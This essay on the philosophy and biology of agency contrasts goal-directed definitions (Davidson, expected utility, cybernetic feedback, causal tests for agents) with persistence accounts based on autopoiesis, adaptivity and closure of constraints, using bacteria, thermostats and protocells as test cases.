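# Agency as Persistence Under Constraints: The Case For and Against Defining Agents Without Goals

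## What counts as a goal, a constraint and persistence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what that capacity consists in, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar illustrates the main disagreement. The bacterium cannot steer, but swims roughly straight, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is getting denser, so over many runs it drifts towards the source. On one description, the bacterium is seeking sugar, and its movements make sense as a way of reaching that target. On another, it is keeping its metabolism running. Its parts break down all the time, the reactions that rebuild them need fuel, and swimming is one of the processes by which the cell maintains itself.

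A bacterium swimming toward sugar can be described as seeking sugar or as keeping its metabolism running. Both descriptions fit the same movements, but they differ on what would count as failure. If the water around the sugar also contains a poison the cell cannot detect, a bacterium that swims in and dies has succeeded under the first description and failed under the second.

In a goal-directed account, a system is an agent because it pursues a goal or optimises an objective. In a persistence account, it is an agent because it maintains its own identity under constraints. Goal-directed accounts are much more common. The boldest version of the persistence account is that an agent needs no goals at all. How radical this claim is depends on what its defender means by "goal", which has at least four meanings in this literature.

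### Four senses of "goal"

Philosophers of human action usually mean by "goal" a represented end, which the agent has in mind and can reason from. The model comes from Aristotle's practical syllogism, in which one premise corresponds to the agent's goal and the other to the agent's view of how to attain it. For example, I want to stay dry and believe an umbrella will keep me dry, so I take the umbrella. This sense of "goal" is demanding. Donald Davidson, who did much to make it standard, thought that only creatures with language could have the necessary beliefs and desires (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, a theory built on human intentional action has difficulty giving any positive account of simpler forms of agency.

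Economists, decision theorists and many researchers in artificial intelligence use "goal" to mean a ranking of outcomes, which they usually write as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on how to tell agents from other systems, collects several definitions of this type. In decision theory and economics, an agent selects a policy to optimise an objective. On Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a system is an agent if an observer can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective, even if nothing inside the system represents the ranking. A ranking also contains more than an end does. If a traveller's end is to reach Vienna by evening, that doesn't settle whether arriving at midnight is better than staying at home, whereas a ranking of the three outcomes does.

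In a third usage, from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, a goal is a state or path to which a system returns after a disturbance, and the system needs neither a mind nor preferences. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows Nagel and holds that every goal-directed thing has persistence and plasticity. Persistence is a tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation, and plasticity is roughly the ability to get onto that trajectory from different starting points. A beetle that steers by polarised light qualifies, whether or not the beetle or anyone else intends anything. This sense may be too broad, since a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after a push. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If any state an observer can pick out as "preferred" is enough,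 they argue, the concept of agency no longer separates standards that a system generates from functions that somebody else imposes.

Their objection points to the remaining sense of "goal", a function that a designer or user assigns. Hammers are for driving nails because people make and use them for that. A thermostat in an occupied building has a goal in both this sense and Nagel's. If everyone leaves for good, it still has a goal in Nagel's sense, because it keeps bringing the room back to 20 degrees. It no longer has one in the assigned sense, because 20 degrees was the right temperature for the people and never for the thermostat.

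How hard it is to deny that agents need goals therefore depends on what "goal" means. Few theorists would dispute the claim that bacteria do not represent their ends. It is harder to deny that an agent has any state to which it returns, because a system that maintains itself tends to restore the conditions of its own existence when disturbed, and that looks very like a goal in Nagel's sense.

### Two senses of "persistence"

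Nagel uses "persistence" to mean continuing towards a target, as does much of computer science. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, give a formal theory of the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Those conditions determine how committed the agent is. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which concerns systems in which a large language model chooses the actions, lists "goal persistence" as one of three dimensions of agency. A system shows it by changing its strategy when the first attempt fails while keeping the core goal. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require a genuinely goal-directed act to end or continue properly, which means that the agent recognises success, persists in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or gives up coherently.

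Persistence can also mean continuing to exist as the same thing. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) uses the word for a program keeping its identity from one run to the next, and adds that this identity should not be so sensitive to disturbance that it dissolves. The idea appeared earlier in biology. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela set out their theory of living things as self-producing systems. The cybernetician Stafford Beer, in his preface to the book, compared such a system to a homeostat, a device that holds some critical variable within limits. On their theory, the critical variable in a living system is the system's own organisation, so the system can survive even if all its measurable properties change.

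Persistence in Nagel's sense is the steady pursuit of a target, while in Beer's sense it is continued existence as the same thing. A dog that chases a car into heavy traffic is persistent in Nagel's sense but may soon be killed. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years, continuing to exist with no evident target. Only a theory that defines agency by continued existence is a persistence account. A theory that defines agency by the steady pursuit of a target is a goal-directed account, even if it calls that pursuit "persistence".

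### Identity

Identity here means whatever must stay the same for a system to count as still existing. It might be a way of being organised, a physical pattern or, in a person, a set of commitments. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines it for agents generally as what remains the same over time about whatever one designates as an agent, so it depends on the level at which one picks the agent out. A bacterium, for example, replaces most of its molecules over its life, so a list of molecules cannot be its identity. When it divides in two, the original cell ceases to exist but its way of being organised continues in both new cells, so whether the bacterium has persisted depends on which of these counts as its identity.

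The philosopher Hans Jonas also distinguished between an identity that a thing has and one that people grant it. A clock is one thing because people with a use for clocks treat it as one. Jonas wrote that a living system's identity, by contrast, is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn this into an argument in *Defining Agency*. If every system needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, the observer, who is also a system, would need another observer, and so on without end, so some things must mark themselves off. If the argument works, it shows that some identities do not depend on an observer, but it does not establish which ones.

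### Constraints and objectives

Persistence accounts replace the target with limits. A constraint, as the word is used here, rules options out without ranking those that remain; an objective ranks them. Compare two instructions that one might give to a foraging robot:

- Stay above zero energy.
- Get as much energy as possible.

Suppose the robot has three routes, which would leave it with 2, 5 and 9 units of energy. The objective selects the route to 9, while the constraint permits all three and doesn't rank them. If the only routes lead to −1 and −4, the objective selects −1, but the constraint rules out both and leaves the robot with no acceptable option. So a constraint can permit several options or none, whereas an objective over a finite list of options always selects exactly one, barring ties. One of the harder questions about a persistence account is what it can offer when the constraint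 permits too many options.

The formal difference between a goal and a constraint is smaller than it looks. We can always rewrite "stay above zero" as a ranking that grades every outcome above zero as 1 and the rest as 0, then tell the robot to get the higher grade. A defender of goal-directed accounts will say that the constraint was therefore a coarse goal all along. A critic can answer that the rewriting adds nothing to what the robot does, and that we learn little about goals from a notation that can turn any limit into one. The disagreement matters most when the limit is survival.

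Biologists also use "constraint" for a physical structure, such as a membrane or an enzyme, that channels the flow of matter and energy. Such a structure is different from the limits a system must stay within to exist, although it can help the system stay within them, as a cell's membrane does.

### Norms

A limit on a system does not by itself make anything good or bad for that system. A bridge has a maximum load, but if it collapses, that is bad for the people who needed it, not for the bridge. A norm is a standard by which a system's activity can go well or badly for the system itself. As Barandiaran and colleagues put it, planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, whereas an agent can fail by its own norm. Two of their examples show that an action must both originate in the system and be governed by a norm the system generates. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate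 in that person's body, but they are not actions because they are not governed by any norm the person generates. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies the kitten's own norm, since the kitten will die if it gets too cold, but the mother is the one acting.

When no designer supplies such a standard, defenders of the persistence view usually ground it in need. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces normativity to an agent's need to maintain its own organisation. For example, sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it because they affect whether the cell survives.

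Barandiaran and colleagues do not keep norms and goals separate, although their account seems to allow standards without goals. In a footnote, they observe that "norm" generally applies to a procedure or limit that a system must respect, and "goal" to a specific state, such as reaching a position or grasping an object. They then say they will use the words interchangeably because, in minimal cases, both capture a condition that a process must achieve. This is harmless for their purposes, but it removes the distinction needed to decide whether something can be an agent without having goals.

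### The no-goals claim and the derived-goals claim

The no-goals claim is that a system can be an agent without having any goals. It is easily confused with the weaker derived-goals claim, which is that agents have goals, but only because they first maintain themselves. On the weaker view, sugar is a goal that a bacterium seeks because its metabolism would stop without fuel.

The closest thing to a classic statement of the stronger thesis is *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, a chapter of Maturana and Varela's book. ("Teleonomy" is a biologist's word for apparent purposiveness without a purposing mind.) They argued that purpose is part of how people describe living systems and is unnecessary for understanding how those systems are organised. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, explain the thinking behind this. Nobody thinks that a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve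 its existence, and Maturana and Varela's theory, known as the autopoietic theory, views organisms the same way. On this theory, organisms are natural phenomena that simply occur, without goals, freedom to choose, or any consideration of what is good or bad for them.

That list excludes choice and norms as well as goals. It is doubtful that what remains is an agent, and Villalobos and Ward themselves include "agency" with purpose and valuation in the vocabulary whose use they question. Maturana and Varela therefore support the thesis that living things have no goals much more strongly than the thesis that *agents* have none. Even their admirers find the position hard to hold. Beer welcomed the book as the destruction of teleology and praised its "purposelessness", but in the same sentence he allowed a human being the one "purpose" (the inverted commas are his) of keeping his identity.

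Most other authors who might be cited for agency without goals hold only the derived-goals claim. The enactivists kept Maturana and Varela's self-producing organism but put purposes and norms back into it. Barandiaran and colleagues quote with approval Jonas's remark about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", but they do without the mental representation of goals. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still treats agency as a form of organised autonomy and still speaks of purposive systems, from the protocell to the human being. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) introduces biological agency to general readers as the idea that life "devises its own goals". *On Goal-Models*, a forum post, applies a version of the claim to persons, suggesting that people select the goals and plans that best fit their identities. All of these accounts keep goals, and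 they differ from a goal-directed account over where goals come from.

The derived-goals claim can still be a substantial thesis. It implies that a system with no stake in its own continuation has no goals of its own, however reliably it reaches its targets, and many defenders of goal-directed accounts would reject that.

### Seven test cases

A definition of agency has to give some answer about each of the following, and the answers will not all be comfortable.

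The biological persistence accounts took the bacterium as their founding case, and it challenges any theory that requires an agent to represent its ends. The thermostat is its artificial counterpart, which reliably restores a state in which it has no stake. A chess program poses the same problem with much greater skill. It ranks positions and finds the moves that lead to better ones, but losing has no effect on it, and it continues to exist because people keep copies of it.

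A candle flame helps to keep itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. It goes out when this activity stops. A rock lasts millions of years longer without doing anything to persist. In the comments on *Decomposing Agency*, a forum post about capabilities without desires, one commenter proposed that an agent is first of all a persistent boundary. Commenters then disagreed about whether a cubic metre of rock, which has such a boundary, also has anything that deserves to be called an interior.

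A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears its abdomen. The act is vigorous and well aimed, and it may help preserve the colony, though not the bee. A person who dies for a cause does something similar, but she may have thought about it for years, may understand exactly what she is giving up, and may say that she could not have remained herself had she done anything else.

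## The standard view: agents pursue goals

A persistence account has difficulty explaining the honeybee that dies stinging a mammal or the person who dies for a cause. A goal-directed account can explain both, because a goal can be anything, including one whose pursuit kills the agent. Partly for this reason, most theorists of agency begin from some version of the goal-directed account. The versions differ because they were developed for different problems. A philosopher who wants to know why somebody flipped a switch needs a different definition of "goal" from an engineer who wants a torpedo to hit a moving ship.

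### Desires and beliefs

The version most familiar to philosophers comes from a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. Suppose someone flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson calls such a pair the "primary reason" for an action: a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include cravings but also moral views, social conventions, passing whims, and even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint in someone who never thinks it worth doing. The account also covers the person who dies for a cause, since loyalty to the cause is a pro attitude.

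In Davidson's example, a woman flips a switch, and the light warns a prowler that someone is at home. Davidson holds that flipping the switch and warning the prowler are one event under two descriptions. The woman's reason explains the event under the first description but not the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conception of action that grew out of this work counts an event as an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Warning the prowler is therefore something she did, although she didn't mean to.

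Davidson argued that a desire and a belief explain an action only if they cause it. Suppose James wants to please his mother, believes that going to church will please her, and goes to church. He may still have gone only to hear the choir. In that case he had a reason to go that wasn't the reason he went, because it didn't cause him to go. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein had held that reasons explain an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern rather than by causing it, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but replied that fitting the pattern doesn't settle whether the driver raised his arm for that reason or for some other.

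A movement can be caused by an intention without being an action. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber intends to rid himself of the weight of a man on his rope by loosening his grip, and the intention unnerves him so much that his hand opens. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he didn't act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such "deviant causal chains" the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. The theory's defenders answer that the mental states must cause the action in the right way, but that way is hard to specify. Davidson came to think that nobody could define freedom to act without using the notion of intention again.

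A persistence account also has to rule out similar accidents, so this gap doesn't count in its favour. A spasm that happens to jerk an animal out of the path of a falling rock keeps the animal alive, but it isn't an action.

### Preferences and expected utility

A desire for light explains why somebody flips a switch. It doesn't tell us how much risk of an electric shock she would accept to get the light. Decision theory deals with such trade-offs by putting a ranking in place of the single desired end. Its central result is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The theorem concerns an agent choosing among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In its usual modern statement, it places four conditions on the agent's preferences:

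- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, for that agent, as getting B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. The shared chance of C makes no difference.

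If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, we can assign each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The preferences determine the utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

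The traveller who wants to reach Vienna by evening prefers arriving by evening to arriving at midnight, and arriving at midnight to staying at home. We can set the utility of staying at home at 0 and of arriving by evening at 1. Continuity implies that some gamble between staying at home and arriving by evening is as good for her as a certain arrival at midnight. If that gamble has a 60% chance of arriving by evening and a 40% chance of staying at home, the utility of arriving at midnight is 0.6.

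She must now choose between a flight and a train. The flight has a 70% chance of getting her there by evening and a 30% chance of being cancelled, which would leave her at home, so its expected utility is 0.7. The train has a 30% chance of arriving by evening and otherwise arrives at midnight, so its expected utility is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.72. If she meets the four conditions, she takes the train, and we can predict this without having seen her choose between trains and planes.

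The utility numbers only summarise a pattern in her preferences. The theorem doesn't require her to think about utility or her brain to contain anything that corresponds to the numbers, and it doesn't restrict what she prefers. Defenders of the conditions often argue that a trader could take all the money of anyone who violated them, while critics object that some utility function will fit any behaviour.

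Continuity matters most for a persistence account, because a limit that takes absolute priority over an agent's other preferences violates it. Suppose the foraging robot prefers ending up with 9 units of energy to ending up with 5, and prefers 5 to running out. Continuity implies that at some small enough risk of running out, a gamble on 9 is as good for the robot as a certain 5. If the robot would refuse every such gamble, however small the risk, no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function represents its preferences. A robot that cares only about staying above zero meets all four conditions, because its limit amounts to a ranking with just two grades, so the theorem can accommodate a limit that is the agent's only concern. People sometimes talk as if avoiding death took absolute priority for them, but they accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as when they cross a busy road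 to buy milk.

### Feedback and fields

Engineers needed a notion of purpose that would apply to machines. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a system acting to close the gap between how things are and some other state.

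In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in time or space to something else. They admit that this is vague and offer a sharper notion, negative feedback, in which the system's current distance from the goal controls what it does next, so that it corrects its errors. A clock, though useful and orderly, does not move towards a final condition, whereas a torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose built into the way it works.

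Their best evidence that animals and machines share this structure is that both can fail in the same way. A person who lifts a glass of water decides to drink but doesn't choose which muscles to contract. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, the hand swings from side to side as the glass nears the mouth, and the swings grow until the water spills. A target-seeking machine that overcorrects also swings past its target, and each overshoot leads to a larger one. The account also answers an old objection to purposes in science, that they require a future event to cause an earlier one. The torpedo responds to its present error, so its behavior doesn't depend on the collision ever happening.

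Feedback isn't always present during a purposeful act, however. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a snake's strike as purposeful even though it is too fast for signals from the eye to correct it. Nagel's two marks, persistence and plasticity, avoid this difficulty because they describe what a system does without specifying its mechanism.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argue that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger field surrounding it. After making a ball of dung, a dung beetle has to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. When experimenters put shields on beetles' heads to block their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that polarised light in the sky directs the beetle. They add that a route stored inside the animal would fail at the first stumble.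 Similarly, they argue that cells in an embryo are kept on course by chemical gradients that span many cells. They even regard a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, with gravity as the field.

If Babcock and McShea are right, an organism can behave in a goal-directed way with no inner goal. But the shield experiment supports only a weaker claim. A hiker may get lost without a compass, but the compass didn't choose her destination. Similarly, the light gives the beetle a bearing, but it also falls on beetles with no dung to protect, and nothing in it makes a beetle leave the pile. Babcock and McShea accept that whether something in a field behaves in a goal-directed way also depends on its internal mechanisms. The beetle clearly doesn't need an inner map of its destination, but it may still have a goal of its own in some less demanding sense.

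Babcock and McShea also separate goal-directedness from agency, which they define as control from within. Two swimmers may follow the same path away from the shore, one carried by a rip current and the other swimming to escape noisy children, but only the second is acting as an agent. Surprisingly, this definition gives the bacterium more agency when it moves aimlessly, with no gradient of food to steer it from outside, than when it climbs towards sugar. Babcock and McShea embrace this result, while noting that such a bacterium eventually starves. Many theorists on both sides would take the result as a reason to doubt the definition, since the cell gains agency just as it loses its target and its means of staying alive.

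### Tests for goals

Dennett's intentional stance lets us test for agency without finding a mechanism. We could predict a chess program's next move by tracing its code line by line, but it is much easier to ask which move would help it win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett holds that such predictive success makes it appropriate to attribute agency and mental states. Many philosophers also require internal states that actually represent the goal.

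Treating a system as if it had a goal can also predict its behaviour when it is not an agent. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so behaves just as a system trying to stop the water would. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed a formal version of Dennett's idea, in which a system is an agent if an objective lets us describe its behaviour more briefly. *Discovering Agents* objects that this definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. The definition also can't work when a system has only two possible actions, because the description is already as short as it can be.

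The paper's alternative is to ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on when the room is at 18 and off when it reaches 20. If someone replaced the heater with a cooling unit but didn't change the thermostat, the thermostat would still switch the unit on at 18 degrees. The room would then get colder, and because it would stay below 20, the unit would stay on. The thermostat can correct for an open window, but it can't adjust to a change in what its own action does, so by this test it isn't an agent.

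The thermostat does pass if we count the process that created it as part of the system. If its designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would have made the thermostat switch on above 20 degrees. According to the paper, the same is true of most programs that learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error with rewards. The training process adapts to changes in the effects of actions, but the finished program usually doesn't, because it has stopped learning.

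The bacterium seems to be a similar case. If sugar became poisonous without a change in how the cell detects it, an individual bacterium would keep swimming towards it, although its descendants might evolve to avoid it over many generations. On a strict reading of the test, the goal would then belong to the lineage and its evolution, not to the cell. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the individual bacterium is a clear case of an agent.

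The test can also distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. When experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, it starts trying to go left. It does the same if they change the ice so that the mouse usually slips.

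Next, the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse no longer has reason to adjust to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If they then make its choice have no effect on its position, it also stops adjusting to where the cheese is. A variable counts as a goal if the mouse's policy responds to it for its own sake, and only so long as the mouse's choices can affect it.

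*Discovering Agents* proves that this procedure recovers the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. It assumes, among other things, that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation and that experimenters can make the necessary changes in a way the agent can learn about. Without such assumptions, the procedure can find agents that aren't there. The proof shows how to locate ideal goal-pursuers, but gives less guidance about a real animal that adapts slowly or only partly.

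MacDermott, Fox and colleagues allow for this by treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They propose measuring how quickly a system adapts to a change, how well it does afterwards, how many kinds of change it can handle and how easily it can take up new goals. They would also measure how many options the system has, how much its actions affect the world, how consistent its goals are from one decision to the next, and whether it tends to preserve itself. The results needn't form a single scale. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is more consistent than a human in what it pursues but has far fewer options.

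On the standard view, self-preservation is a means to a goal, because a system that ceases to exist can't go on pursuing one. This reverses the derived-goals claim. MacDermott and colleagues argue that satellite navigation systems are somewhat goal-directed but show no tendency to preserve themselves. If they are right, a system can have goals without having a stake in its own survival.

### What the view buys

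All of these versions are supposed to let us predict what a system will do in circumstances nobody has observed. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda gives the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, and run straight on if the gazelle had done so. We can say this knowing almost nothing about a cheetah's nerves and muscles. A complete description of how the cheetah's muscles moved in one chase would not, by itself, let us work out how they would have moved in another.

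Goals also let us group behaviours that work in very different ways. An amoeba follows chemicals to its prey and engulfs it rather than running and biting, but we can still explain its behaviour by the goal of catching prey. White blood cells called neutrophils chase bacteria in much the same way, although they protect the health of the body they belong to. A single organism can also pursue one goal by different means. The single-celled pond organism *Stentor roeseli* responds to a persistent irritant by switching between several ways of avoiding it, in an order that isn't random. Describing only the mechanism behind each response would leave out that they are all ways of avoiding the irritant.

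Fulda argues that, in general, if an agent did one thing to reach its goal, it would, other things being equal, have done something else if the circumstances had called for it. The goal explains why an animal made certain movements rather than others, but the animal's body causes them.

A goal also gives us a standard of success. We can judge whether the cheetah caught the gazelle, or how far a torpedo missed its target. With a utility function, we can also measure smaller failures. If the traveller takes the flight, she gives up 0.02 in expected utility even if she lands on time, so we can separate a poor choice from bad luck. A limit alone can't show which of two options is the poorer choice if both satisfy it. A persistence account without goals therefore needs another way to grade performance, or an explanation of why agents can do without one.

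### The bearer of the goals

The theories in this section disagree about what a goal is, but each starts with something that already has one. Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with "any object, relatively abstracted from its surroundings for study". The expected-utility theorem begins with a set of preferences and assumes they all belong to one agent. Davidson's theory begins with a person's beliefs and desires. Critics objected that this leaves out the agent, because mental states cause movements and nobody seems to do anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele replied that a human agent is simply a human being who acts. This may be a good answer for human beings, because we can usually count them without a theory of agency.

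Babcock and McShea define agency as control from within, so their definition depends on where the inside ends. They admit in *Agency as Internal Control* that this is often unclear, and that for many kinds of behaviour the agent may be the ant colony rather than the individual ant. They don't see this as a problem, since they think agency comes in degrees anyway.

The causal test has a more exact version of the same problem. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal. If the model leaves out the decision, the procedure identifies a later effect of the decision in its place. Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the model includes the people who designed it, and the test provides no rule for deciding whether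 to include them.

Where we draw the boundary of a thermostat system may not matter much. An engineer can include the heater, the room or the designers as the problem requires, and the thermostat works the same way regardless. A bacterium is different because it continually makes and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water around it. If it stops, it soon breaks up, and there is no longer a cell that anyone could say has a goal.

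## Living things: agency as self-production

Maturana and Varela's theory of living things is based on autopoiesis, in which a system continuously produces the parts and boundary that make it up. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "production".

### How a cell produces itself

Barandiaran gives the example of a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, in which three reactions form a loop:

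- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food that enters from outside, and W is waste that leaves. The M molecules join up into a membrane around the rest. Over one turn of the loop, the three reactions use one A and one F and produce two A's, one M and one W. The extra A makes up for others that break down. The membrane keeps A, B and C close enough together to go on reacting, so the loop would stop without it. The membrane also depends on the loop, because nothing else replaces its molecules as they decay.

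Suppose the membrane loses 100 molecules a minute. The loop then has to turn 100 times a minute to replace them, which takes 100 molecules of food. If the membrane lets in only 80 molecules of food a minute, it shrinks by 20 molecules a minute and eventually breaks. If it lets food in much too fast, the cell bursts.

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela contrast living systems with cars and crystals. Many processes happen inside a car, but none of them makes pistons or doors. A crystal is defined by how its parts are arranged in space, so it can stay the same crystal while nothing happens in it. A cell can't persist this way, because the relations that define it are processes and vanish when those processes stop.

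Maturana and Varela also distinguish a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of system it is, from its structure, the actual parts and relations that realise that organisation in a particular case. In the protocell, the organisation is the loop in which reactions make a membrane that holds the reactions together, while the structure includes the cell's current size, shape and molecules. The loop keeps itself going whether or not anyone observes it, so Maturana and Varela conclude that the cell has its own identity, whereas the boundary of a car depends on what an observer treats as its inputs and outputs.

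### The case against purposes

Maturana and Varela's denial of purpose starts with machines. They argue that the use people make of a machine is not part of its organisation, and that talk of purpose is a shortcut for describing it. If I tell you that a device is for peeling apples, you can guess that it has a blade and something to hold the apple. But the purpose belongs to my description and plays no part in how the device operates. They apply the same reasoning to organisms. In *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, they reject the view that purposes, even if they cause nothing, are an essential part of what defines a living thing. Maturana writes more bluntly in his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* that any attempt to characterise living systems by purpose or function was "doomed to fail".

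They write that autopoietic machines "subordinate all changes to the maintenance of their own organization" and actively compensate for disturbances, which sounds like a description of something with an aim and so seems to conflict with their denial. However, they present this as a consequence of the definition, and read that way it is consistent with the denial. A system that lost its organisation would no longer be that system, so any system still in existence has undergone only changes that its organisation could survive. Similarly, every bridge still standing has carried only loads it could bear, and we don't infer from this that the bridge was trying to stay up.

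Maturana and Varela give good reason to think that we can specify a cell's organisation without mentioning purposes, but it doesn't follow that cells have none. A cell's weight plays no part in its organisation either, yet observers didn't invent it. To conclude that cells have no purposes, Maturana and Varela need the further premise that purposes can exist only as part of a system's organisation or as part of somebody's description. Their successors reject this premise.

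Maturana and Varela's claim that living things have no goals also rules out norms. On their view, when a cell dies, its self-production ends, but nothing has gone wrong for the cell.

### How norms came back

The theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, had made purposes dispensable, but Varela himself helped to reverse that position. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) write that since Kant it had become customary to treat purpose in organisms as a bias added by the observer, so that a cell behaves only "as if" it had ends. They propose instead that autopoiesis is the foundation for purposes that belong to the organism.

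The explanation depends on precariousness, the condition of a system whose parts and processes would decay if its own activity stopped. Chemical bonds hold a rock together whether or not the rock does anything. A cell has to keep working to stay in existence, so, Barandiaran and colleagues argue, there is always something that it ought to do, for its own sake and not for an observer's. (The free energy principle, a mathematical theory of persistence, makes no such sharp division between rocks and cells.)

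Saying that the protocell "ought" to feed goes beyond what the chemistry shows. If it will fall apart unless it takes in 100 molecules of food a minute, then it needs to feed at that rate to survive, but a critic can still ask why survival is good for it. Defenders reply that this standard for feeding is part of what the cell is, since a cell that didn't meet it would not exist. Although this explains why the standard applies to the cell, it may not explain why meeting it matters to the cell.

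Ezequiel Di Paolo found a different gap in 2005. Bare self-production separates life from death, but it leaves no room for illness, hunger or improvement. Suppose two protocells each lose 100 membrane molecules a minute. One gets 100 molecules of food a minute and the other gets 80, so the second cell's membrane is thinning. For now both still produce their own parts and boundary, and self-production is all or nothing, so both are fully autopoietic. By this standard, we can't say the starving cell is doing worse at any point before it disintegrates, and after that there is no cell left to assess.

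Di Paolo's remedy is adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect, at least when it is close to the limits of its survival, whether it is heading towards them or away from them, and it acts to reverse any tendency towards them. The starving protocell would be adaptive if thinning made its membrane let in more food. The bacterium that tumbles more when sugar gets scarcer is adaptive. In Di Paolo's account, an adaptive system senses a bad tendency, activates a response, overturns the tendency and then switches the response off.

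Adaptivity is a standard by which a cell can do better or worse while it is alive, but it is limited because it applies only to movement relative to a boundary. Moving towards starvation counts as worse than moving away from it, but neither of two equally safe, well-fed states counts as better than the other. Adaptivity may therefore be closer to a constraint than to a utility function, even though its defenders talk of purposes.

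Some theorists count only adaptive systems as agents, while others think a simpler kind of agency comes first. Neither view requires abandoning Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, regard autopoiesis as part of a wider tradition and argue that in most cases it is compatible with ideas such as adaptive interaction and the intrinsic instability of living systems.

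### Closure of constraints

Living things take in matter and energy, so it isn't obvious in what sense they produce themselves. Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno answer by separating what flows through an organism from the structures that channel the flow. These structures are constraints in the biologist's sense, meaning that each affects a process without being changed by it over the time in question. An organism achieves closure of constraints when each of these structures depends on at least one other for its upkeep and helps maintain at least one other.

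The heart and lungs are an example. The heart drives blood round the body and is little changed by a single beat. Over weeks, however, its proteins break down, and its cells need oxygen to replace them. That oxygen comes through the lungs, whose thin walls control how it passes into the blood and are hardly altered by a single breath. But lung tissue also wears out, and its repair depends on the blood that the heart pumps. The body is open to matter, since oxygen enters it and leaves as carbon dioxide and water, but constraints such as the heart and lungs maintain one another.

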